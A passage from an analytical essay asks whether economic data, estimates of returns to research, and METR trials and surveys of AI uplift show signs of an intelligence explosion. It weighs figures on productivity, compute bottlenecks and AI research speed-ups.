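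By July 2026 the lab had expanded its set to twelve indicators, adding measures such as interest rates and energy use, and saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". It graded two as strong evidence: capital's share of income, and the share of business assets made up of software and research. It graded four as mild evidence, including real interest rates and electricity generation, and the other six as neutral, including the growth of output, labour productivity and total factor productivity.

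The grade "strong evidence" is weaker than it sounds, because an indicator can earn it just by continuing an old trend. The lab reports that both "strong" indicators did so. To assign grades, the lab fits a trend to each indicator up to 2019, then simulates what would have happened if the trend had gone flat after 2010. An indicator is graded "strong" if it is higher than 95% of the simulations and "mild" if it is higher than 80%. Chance alone would put about two or three of the twelve indicators in the mild or strong groups. Six are in those groups, but several of them may reflect a single investment boom.

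The Bureau of Labor Statistics has published more recent data on labour productivity and pay. The table's earlier figures for pay and labour's share come from its release on the last quarter of 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth | 1.5% a year, 2007–2019 | 2.3% a year since late 2019 |
| Total factor productivity growth | 1.0% a year, 2000–2014 | No break from recent levels by July 2026 |
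| Labour's share of business output | 53.8%, end of 2025 | 52.7%, third quarter of 2026 |
| Real hourly pay, change over a year | +1.3%, end of 2025 | +0.7%, third quarter of 2026 |

Labour productivity growth is 0.8 percentage points higher than in the previous business cycle, but growth in that cycle was unusually slow. The current rate is only 0.1 points above the average since 1947. The current cycle also began three years before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't be responsible for all of the improvement.

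Productivity grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. The first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.6% (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). The revision was larger than the difference between the two business cycles, so we can conclude very little from a single quarter. Growth over the full year was steadier, at 2.4% after revision, compared with 2.1% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the year.

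Capital's share provides the most support for a singularity. Labour's share is the lowest since the series began in 1947, which leaves 47.3% for everything else. If that rises by 0.42 points a year, the rate Nordhaus estimated for this part of the economy after 2000, it will reach 80% in about 2104, close to his original date. But labour's share fell by 1.1 points in three quarters of 2026, and at that pace capital's share would reach 80% in about 2049. Three quarters are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison shows that the projected date is unreliable.

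Pay growth does not fit the model. In Nordhaus's simulation, wages grow faster and faster while capital's share of income rises, but real hourly pay grew only 0.7% over the last year. The figures are not exactly comparable, because his wage test adjusted for the prices of what firms produce instead of consumer prices. A rising capital share with slow pay growth could equally come from higher profit margins, without a singularity.

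### Whether the statistics miss the growth

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank FAI, reports that between 2002 and 2024 growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

Kurzweil replied in his 2024 book that official output leaves out most of the value of free digital products. He estimated that social media gave Americans over $1 trillion of value a year but added only $36 billion of advertising revenue to GDP. The larger figure is about 5% of American GDP, so if this value grew from nothing over fifteen years, it would have added roughly 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. Even on Kurzweil's estimate, counting the missing value would not turn ordinary growth into an explosion. Nordhaus made a similar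 calculation for personal internet use and got 0.7% of GDP in 2015, or 0.04 percentage points of annual growth since 1995.

Earlier economic statistics also left out much of the value of indoor plumbing, anaesthetics and antibiotics. The gap between measured and actual value could hide an acceleration today only if it were growing faster than it did then.

Nordhaus also looked for unmeasured improvements in the software that businesses use. If statisticians miss improvements in airlines' software, for example, they will underestimate the airlines' inputs and count the extra flights as a rise in total factor productivity. If this were happening everywhere, productivity growth would speed up across the industries that use computers. From 1987 to 2014, productivity grew by 7.6% a year in the industry that makes computers and electronics and by 2.7% in air transport, the next fastest, but there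 was no general acceleration. This is a good test for business software, but it can't detect value that goes straight to consumers.

### Whether an explosion would show in time

A more serious objection is that economy-wide data would reveal an intelligence explosion only after it had happened. In a forum thread about Nordhaus's paper and with the same title, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a commenter argued that self-accelerating improvement in machine intelligence is "almost by definition invisible in present data". The data would look normal until the threshold was crossed, after which the change would be obvious without a statistical test.

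The weighted average from the start of this section shows why this is plausible. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $100 billion in July 2026, or roughly 0.3% of American GDP. Doubling their real output in a year would add at most about 0.3 percentage points to economic growth, well within the normal variation from year to year. An explosion driven by software inside a few laboratories could therefore go through several rounds before it noticeably changed the national accounts.

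Nordhaus thought there would be plenty of warning. The introduction to the journal version, which Climateer Invest's *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reprints, says that the tests "can give early warning signs". In his model, capital's share rises for decades before growth accelerates. But this long warning comes from the model's slow accumulation of capital, so the model doesn't show that a fast explosion in software would give similar warning.

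The better reply is that some indicators depend on what people expect. Investors who think everyone will soon be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates. Firms that expect AI to be very profitable will order chips and power stations before the profits arrive. The Stanford lab finds mild signs of this. Real interest rates are high, though not "decisively outside of the historical distribution", and electricity generation is growing slightly faster than usual.

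However, these indicators signal a coming explosion only if investors expect one, and investors can be wrong. Information-processing equipment has risen as a share of business equipment, but only to the level of the early 2000s, and no singularity followed then. Interest rates can rise for other reasons, such as government borrowing. Early indicators can therefore help detect a change, but they can't confirm that it is an explosion.

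Sufficiently fast economic growth would be much stronger evidence. FAI fitted a simple statistical model to American GDP since late 2020 and found that even one quarter of 10% annualised growth would fall far outside the range predicted for 2026 and 2027, though a quarter of 5% would not. Elon Musk's forecast of double-digit growth "within 12 to 18 months", which FAI quoted in January 2026, would therefore be a good test, but that period has not yet ended. Growth of more than 5% in 2027, which an OpenAI employee guessed, would be weak evidence even if it happened.

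### Slow payoffs from earlier technologies

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," an observation now called the Solow paradox. Firms had been buying computers for decades, but productivity growth did not pick up until the 1990s. Computers eventually raised productivity, but the faster growth lasted only about a decade, ending in the mid-2000s.

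One explanation is that firms have to reorganise before a new technology raises output. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a day. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units a day, and measured productivity falls by 10%, because statisticians don't count the redesign as output. Two years later the ten return to their usual jobs and the firm makes 120 units a day. Measured productivity is now 20% higher than at the start, which overstates the gain from AI because part of the increase is a return on the uncounted redesign.

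The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, and two colleagues called this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises. It gives a good reason not to dismiss AI over weak early figures. But a useless technology would also produce weak figures at first, so anyone who uses the J-curve to defend a forecast should say when the rise will start and how large it will be.

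It is also unclear how well earlier technologies predict the effects of AI. An early reader told Nordhaus that businesses had needed years or decades to learn to use steam and electricity. Nordhaus answered that those technologies multiplied human work, while a singularity would replace human intelligence. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite. His point applies only once the work needs no people. Until then, AI is another tool that people have to learn to use, and the earlier delays are a reasonable guide.

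### From faster tasks to more output

When AI speeds up one part of a job, final output may not rise as much. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) reports a study of software development by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Nor did downloads rise to match.

Both numbers could be right if coding is only part of the work of releasing a program. Suppose it makes up 36%, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and so on. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the whole job takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 times as long, so a team can release 30% more. Even if coding took no time, the team could release only 56% more, because more code can't make up for a shortage of testing. This is Nordhaus's problem of substitution within a single job. The 36% was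 chosen to fit the two numbers, and other explanations are possible, such as programmers writing code that nobody needs.

The same gap appears between investment in AI and its effects on the economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom. Both figures are increases in the level of GDP over the whole boom, not additions to annual growth. The gains are small for such a large building programme because most of the money goes on imports. When a company buys a $30,000 chip from abroad, investment rises by $30,000, but so do imports, which are subtracted in calculating GDP.

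Furman's estimate covers the effects of building and paying for AI, which would be much the same even if the machines turned out to be useless. An intelligence explosion would need gains from using them. Furman called the signs of such gains "debatable and not large", which fits the Stanford lab's neutral grade for total factor productivity.

### Why the productivity figure does not settle the argument

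Most people who expect an intelligence explosion think its economic effects will come after machines have taken over AI research, so they would expect productivity growth to be fairly ordinary now. Modest growth counts against a forecast of rapid growth by 2026, but most of them did not make one.

Critics of these forecasts also expect AI's benefits to be modest so far, however impressive the models are. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think that changes in how people and organisations work will determine how quickly it has effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

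Suppose one forecaster, who expects an explosion around 2030, had given a 75% chance that American labour productivity would grow by between 1.5% and 3% over the latest year, and another, who expects slow adoption, had given 85%. The actual figure, 2.4%, falls within that range, so it would favour slow adoption by only 1.13 to 1. These probabilities are invented, but any two forecasts that both treat ordinary growth as likely will give a similar result. The figure counts more heavily against forecasts like Musk's, which require an abrupt change almost immediately.

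The gap between coding and releases could distinguish the two views sooner. It should start to narrow if AI also takes over testing, reviewing and product decisions, but stay wide even as the models improve if organisations are the main obstacle. Productivity will become more informative once AI can do the work of the best AI researchers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take that prospect seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. If productivity is still growing by about 2% a year five years after AI reaches that level, that would be strong evidence for their view, while several years of growth above 10% would be strong evidence against it.

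## Measuring whether research yields diminishing returns

Economic statistics would probably reveal an intelligence explosion too late to serve as a warning. Researchers can test the mechanism sooner by measuring how quickly a technology becomes harder to improve, because Good's argument holds only if each improvement adds more research ability than the next one requires.

### The condition for a runaway

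Most of this work relies on an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to single technologies. With *g*(*A*) for the growth rate of a technology *A*, it is

*g*(*A*) = *θL*^(*λ*) / *A*^(*β*)

*L* is the amount of research and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* describes how much progress speeds up when more people work at once. Twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast if *λ* is 1, but less than twice as fast if it is lower, because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* describes how much harder improvements become as the technology advances.

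If *β* is positive and the amount of research stays the same, growth slows down. For growth to stay steady, research effort must keep rising, and the technology then grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as research effort. This ratio is the returns to research, *r*. When *λ* is 1, the technology doubles *r* times each time cumulative research doubles.

If machines do all the research, and *A* measures how efficiently their software uses computers, the same computers can run twice as many machine researchers each time *A* doubles. With *λ* at 1, this would double the rate of progress, but each doubling of *A* also makes the next improvements 2^(*β*) times as hard to find. Since *β* then equals 1/*r*, growth speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

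| *r* | Difficulty after one doubling | Length of the next doubling | Length after ten doublings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 19.5 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 1 times | 1 times |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 0.31 times |
| 1.9 | 1.44 times | 0.72 times | 0.04 times |

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the formula reaches infinity after 41 months when *r* is 1.2 and after 16 months when *r* is 1.9. When *r* is 0.7, the eleventh doubling takes more than seven years. A fairly small error in *r* can therefore change the forecast from an explosion to slowing progress.

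### More researchers for the same progress

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research productivity, the growth that each researcher produces, in various industries, products and firms. They treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by researchers' wages.

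Research productivity had fallen sharply in every area studied. To keep chip density doubling on schedule, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Conversable Economist's *Is it getting harder for research to boost productivity* (2020) describes the same pattern in the American economy as a whole, where the number of researchers multiplied while productivity growth fluctuated slightly.

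In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad cites other studies that found similar declines in medicine and farming. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, but crop yields grew 15% more slowly at the end of that period than at the start, so each dollar bought only about half as much growth.

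Bloom and colleagues conclude that exponential growth continued because rising research effort made up for falling productivity. This counts against Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, in which better computers let people accumulate knowledge faster. Chip designers had far better computers in 2014 than in 1971, yet the industry needed many more designers to keep improving chips at the same pace.

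Research productivity can fall even when *r*, the number of times a technology doubles per doubling of research effort, is above 1. Chip density doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014, assuming one doubling every two years. Yearly research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, so *r* for chips was roughly 5, even though each doubling in density took more people than the last. This didn't lead to an explosion because denser chips didn't produce more engineers. Companies had to hire them, and their supply grew much more slowly than chip density. If software could do the engineers' work, the supply would grow with the technology, and the same record of falling research productivity would be compatible with an explosion.

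But the figure of 5 doesn't apply to AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that Bloom's spending figures cover equipment as well as labour. In an explosion driven by software alone, labour would multiply while the stock of computers stayed about the same, so the relevant *r* is lower.

### Estimates for software and AI

Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* at about 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish. At that value, an intelligence explosion would fizzle out. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, summarizes their results across several kinds of software as an *r* of about 1.25. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

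Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, tried two measures of research effort, the number of published papers in a field and a combination of staff and computing power at OpenAI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also used growth in companies' staff and computing power.

| Estimate | Field and measure of research effort | Central *r* | 90% range |
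|---|---|---:|---:|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess software | 0.83 | |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, by papers | 1.9 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision and reinforcement learning, by papers | Above 1 in both | 0.73–2.09 and 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, by OpenAI's staff and computers | 0.96 | |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models, by companies' staff and computers | About 1 | |

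The value of 0.96 for *r* follows from the growth rates Ho and Whitfill give. OpenAI's computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With computing weighted at two-thirds, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency grew 3-fold. In natural logarithms, software efficiency grew by 1.10 a year and research effort by 1.15, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.96. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as the Rosetta Stone study estimated, *r* rises to about 1.6. If it improves only twofold, *r* falls to 0.6. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress alone could therefore put *r* on either side of 1.

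Research effort is just as hard to measure. Language models use residual connections, which came largely from computer vision, so counting only papers on language misses some of the research behind these models. The chess engine Stockfish improved sharply in 2020 when it adopted neural networks, which owed a great deal to people who had never worked on chess. Counting all AI researchers would be no better, because most of them contributed nothing to chess. Erdil and colleagues often found that no measure of research effort predicted progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference.

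The estimates may also be too high for an explosion on a fixed stock of computers. Some software improvements help mainly in very large training runs, so some of the gains attributed to research may have depended on extra computers. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise *r*.

Chan and colleagues use averages of the paper-based estimates (*λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01) to calculate how fast an explosion could be. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress would become ten times as fast in about 17 months. But a *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which would require them to make one another more productive. Under the more cautious assumption that *λ* is 1, with the same *r*, the explosion still happens, but the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

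### More researchers or better ones

In this model machines become more numerous, whereas Good described machines becoming more intelligent. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the result an "efficiency explosion". Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Ord treats the model as a lower bound, because machines could also use their research time to become more intelligent.

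*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats cheaper machine labour and the ability to do more kinds of research task as separate improvements. Research needs all of its tasks done, so cheap labour on some of them can't replace people on the rest. In this model, a runaway requires the returns to both improvements to exceed 1.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much more useful each improvement would have to make AI for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measured improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Doubling the efficiency of training software adds about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, those 4.5 points must more than double research effort, which requires a gain of roughly 15% a point. Anthropic's engineers estimated that a model 16 points above an early-2025 one made them four times as productive,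 or about 9% a point. At that rate, 4.5 points multiply research effort by only about 1.5.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true average is likely further below the threshold. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing. Their calculation suggests that the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself over that period, but it doesn't rule out that the feedback could soon be strong enough.

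Each round of a feedback loop takes time, and Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless that time approaches zero, however large each improvement is. Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the example with *r* at 1.2, the doubling time drops below three months after only four doublings. To keep pace, developers would then have to improve existing models between training runs or get several doublings from each run. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, as in Kurzweil's double exponential. An *r* above 1 in the standard equation therefore doesn't establish that a mathematical singularity is coming.

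### Whether experiments run out of computers

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and copying the researchers doesn't copy the computers. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two, the quantity that also decides whether Nordhaus's model explodes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out three cases with a fixed stock of computers:

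- If the elasticity is above 1, extra thinking can replace experiments, and a runaway needs only *r* above 1.
- If it is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's share of research costs must exceed 1.
- If it is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, and a runaway happens only if ideas become easier to find as the technology improves.

Even in the middle case, *r* would have to exceed 3, because Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing takes about two-thirds of research costs. Their highest central estimate of *r* is 1.9, which falls to 0.63 when divided by 3 to correct for computing's share.

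Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and staff from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and computing per employee rose by a larger percentage than the relative price fell, as expected if companies can easily substitute one for the other. Their estimate was 2.58, well within the range where a software explosion is possible.

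Whitfill and Wu then measured experiments as the number a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. Each of these experiments became more expensive even as computing got cheaper, because the models grew so quickly. With this measure, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

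The second version describes research better if small experiments are a poor guide to large models, but its data are weaker. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, although it is one of the two inputs they want to study. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. The error would do no harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

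An elasticity below 1 also allows a large temporary speed-up. In Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an elasticity of about 0.83 means that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If researchers and computers have equal weight, the exact ceiling is 32-fold. It falls to 2-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 and rises to 512-fold at 0.9.

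The speed-up wouldn't last, because ideas would still get harder to find. Suppose *r* is 1.2, *λ* is 1, and the full 32-fold speed-up arrives at once. After six doublings, the remaining improvements are 32 times as hard to find, so progress is back to its original pace. Those six doublings take about seven and a half months, compared with 27 months at a steady 4.5 months each. This would be an abrupt jump, but much smaller than the 32-fold figure suggests.

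Machines might overcome the shortage by learning more from small experiments, but in Whitfill and Wu's model this ability has to keep improving. A company that can always learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of full size can run a thousand times as many experiments, but the number still doesn't grow over time. Making training more efficient doesn't help either if companies use the savings to train larger models, because the experiments must then be larger too.

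### Thorstad's case against the singularity

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Such growth would be extraordinary, so the claim needs extraordinary evidence. Ideas get harder to find. A single bottleneck can hold up self-improvement. Physical limits will eventually slow it. Intelligence also seems to rise much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

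Thorstad argues that machine researchers would face the same diminishing returns as human ones, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself. This is right, but *β* already allows for it. The question is whether the number of researchers grows quickly enough to compensate, and we can't tell that from the 18-fold fall in research productivity that he cites for chips.

His example of a bottleneck works like the gap between coding and software releases. If a tenth of a program's running time can't shrink, the program can become at most ten times as fast. AI research may well have a similar limit, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit several years of progress into several months, which is enough for an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. Bottlenecks are a better argument against the sustained growth Thorstad has in mind than against a sudden burst. So are physical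 limits, which Chan and colleagues accept will eventually push *r* below 1.

To support the last reason, Thorstad cites a study in which computing power rose exponentially while performance at chess, Go and other tasks rose only linearly. This result depends partly on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad could fairly reply that neither ratings nor odds measure the ability to design better machines. Defenders of the singularity need to show how that ability grows, and Cunningham's figure of 9% a point is an early and very rough attempt to do so.

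Thorstad's most damaging criticism is of the evidence that growth would continue. Chalmers had supported his claim that design ability keeps pace with intelligence by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a small difference in ability explained why Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one example from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also argues that many people more intelligent than Turing couldn't have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability are different things.

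Estimates of *r* are better evidence than an anecdote about Turing, but they too come from a limited stretch of history. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2 about 700-fold, which is more than nine doublings. Progress over nine doublings partly answers the complaint that the evidence comes from a single moment. But companies were also hiring quickly and buying far more computers throughout those years, so the record can't show whether *r* would stay above 1 for another nine doublings with the computers held fixed. Thorstad is right that defenders haven't yet provided strong evidence that it would.

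### Data that would narrow the range

AI companies already have much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the amount of computing used to train models since 2024, which would improve estimates of algorithmic progress. The researchers also want to know how the companies' research budgets divide between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. No public figures exist for that last category, which is changing fast. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Any estimate of *r* that includes only human researchers will therefore soon be out of date.

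Ho and Whitfill would rather run experiments than collect more historical data. One experiment would randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare the improvements they find. Another would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The main obstacle is that testing a method at the largest scale requires as much computing as training a leading model. A reader of their proposal thought it would be more useful to study why AI still fails at particular research tasks. That would help predict when AI could take over the research, but not how fast progress would be afterwards.

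Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing, or both. But doubling is too small a change to settle the argument about bottlenecks. The next table shows how much total research effort rises when a company adds researchers but no computers, if computing makes up two-thirds of its research costs.

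| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the researchers | Ten times | A hundred times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1.20 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 1.26 times | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 2.58 | 1.30 times | 3.2 times | 20 times |

No manager could reliably tell a 20% gain from a 30% one, but estimates of the gain from having a hundred times as many researchers differ more than tenfold. Few managers have seen a team grow that much. A company could measure the gain with AI researchers by giving some teams a hundred times as many as others, and every team the same computers for experiments.

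## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Until a company runs that experiment, outsiders have to rely on less direct evidence about uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work, and about the pace of progress, or how quickly AI models improve. An intelligence explosion depends on the pace of progress, but uplift is easier to ask people about, and reports often confuse the two.

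Uplift has to be much larger than the gain in progress it causes. Suppose an experiment takes two days to program and three days to run. If AI makes the programming ten times as fast, the experiment takes 3.2 days instead of five, so a researcher completes only 1.6 times as many experiments in the same time. Better methods also account for only part of the improvement in models. The rest comes from training on more computers, and AI assistance doesn't make the chips arrive sooner. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, compares this to the Manhattan Project, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time, because they would still have had to wait for the uranium and plutonium.

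### Scales for measuring the models

METR introduced its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For example, a model that succeeds at 90% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 10% of day-long tasks has a 50% time horizon of two hours. The model might finish the two-hour tasks in minutes. The 3.1 hours mentioned earlier for Mythos Preview is its 80% time horizon, a stricter measure.

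The 2025 paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, closer to the pace since 2024.

The measure becomes unreliable when models can do nearly all the tasks. According to a METR progress report (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so they can't show whether a model's horizon is two days or two weeks. If a set contains only five tasks longer than a day, one extra success raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measure with much longer tasks. But paying experts to spend weeks on a test is expensive, and the times for the new tasks are partly estimates.

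The update also includes tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model by trial and error on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. A long time horizon in software therefore doesn't show that a model could run a research programme.

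The ECI avoids depending on one set of tasks. Its formula uses an ability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α* for each benchmark, so that the model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. When models master one benchmark, a harder one can replace it, as long as some models have scores on both.

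Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. The top score rose about 25 points in 18 months, from 128.8 for OpenAI's leading model in May 2024 to 154.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The estimated range for Gemini 3 Pro is 151.5 to 158.4, a spread equal to about five months of progress at that rate.

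An ECI point has no natural meaning. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about how fast AI is improving need a scale like Celsius, where every degree is the same increase in temperature, and that no such scale exists for AI. For example, a time horizon that doubles every four months is accelerating if we plot it in hours, but steady if we plot its logarithm, as Epoch AI does when it tests for acceleration. Similarly, we can be fairly confident that a model with an ECI score of 154 is better than one scoring 130, but much less confident that a gain from 130 to 142 is as large as one from 142 to 154. Any claim that progress has doubled in speed depends on comparing gains in this way.

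### Trials of uplift

Between February and June 2025, METR ran the best-known experiment on uplift. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

This is strong evidence about those developers and early-2025 tools, but it quickly went out of date. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the original developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, equivalent to uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x. Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

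METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took.

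The bias could be large. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. With AI, six take nine hours and four take two hours, so the total falls from 100 hours to 62 and the true uplift is 1.6x. If the developer holds back the four tasks where AI helps most, the measured uplift is only 1.1x. The bias grows as AI improves, because people then hold back more tasks. METR suggests shorter and better-paid trials, or randomly assigning people, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI. But assigning people would make it even harder to recruit those who rely on AI most.

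### Surveys of uplift

Surveys can reach people who would never join a trial, but those people may not know how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on the wording of the question.

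AI can increase the speed of work more than its value because people take on different tasks when those tasks become quicker. Suppose a researcher used to spend ten hours on an analysis. With AI, the analysis takes five hours, and the researcher spends another hour making an interactive chart that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The researcher has done 30 hours' work in six, a fivefold speed-up. But if the chart adds almost nothing to the project, the value produced per hour is only about 1.7 times what it was. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys count such tasks as the full number of hours they would have taken without AI.

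Even the answers about value may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could inspect the finished work of only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they were better informed or because they overcorrected.

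Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) note in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the average uplift in the company's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in the seven months to April 2026. By October, staff said in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

| Evidence | Period | People | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---:|
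| METR's first trial | Early 2025 | 16 developers | 0.84x |
| METR's second trial | From August 2025 | 47 new developers | 1.04x |
| METR's second trial | From August 2025 | 10 returning developers | 1.2x |
| METR's survey, value of work | Early 2026 | 349 technical workers | 1.4x to 2x |
| METR's survey, speed | Early 2026 | 349 technical workers | 3x |
| Anthropic's staff survey | April 2026 | Technical staff | 4x |
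| Anthropic's Slack polls | October 2026 | Staff who responded | 12x |

The rise from 0.84x to 12x in the table is not a trend, because it reflects differences between people and methods as well as real improvement in AI. Some of the surveys at Anthropic had fewer than 20 respondents, and staff voted in the October polls with emoji. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and criticised the staff survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's report used the survey to argue that the risk was low, so errors in such surveys need not exaggerate what AI can do.

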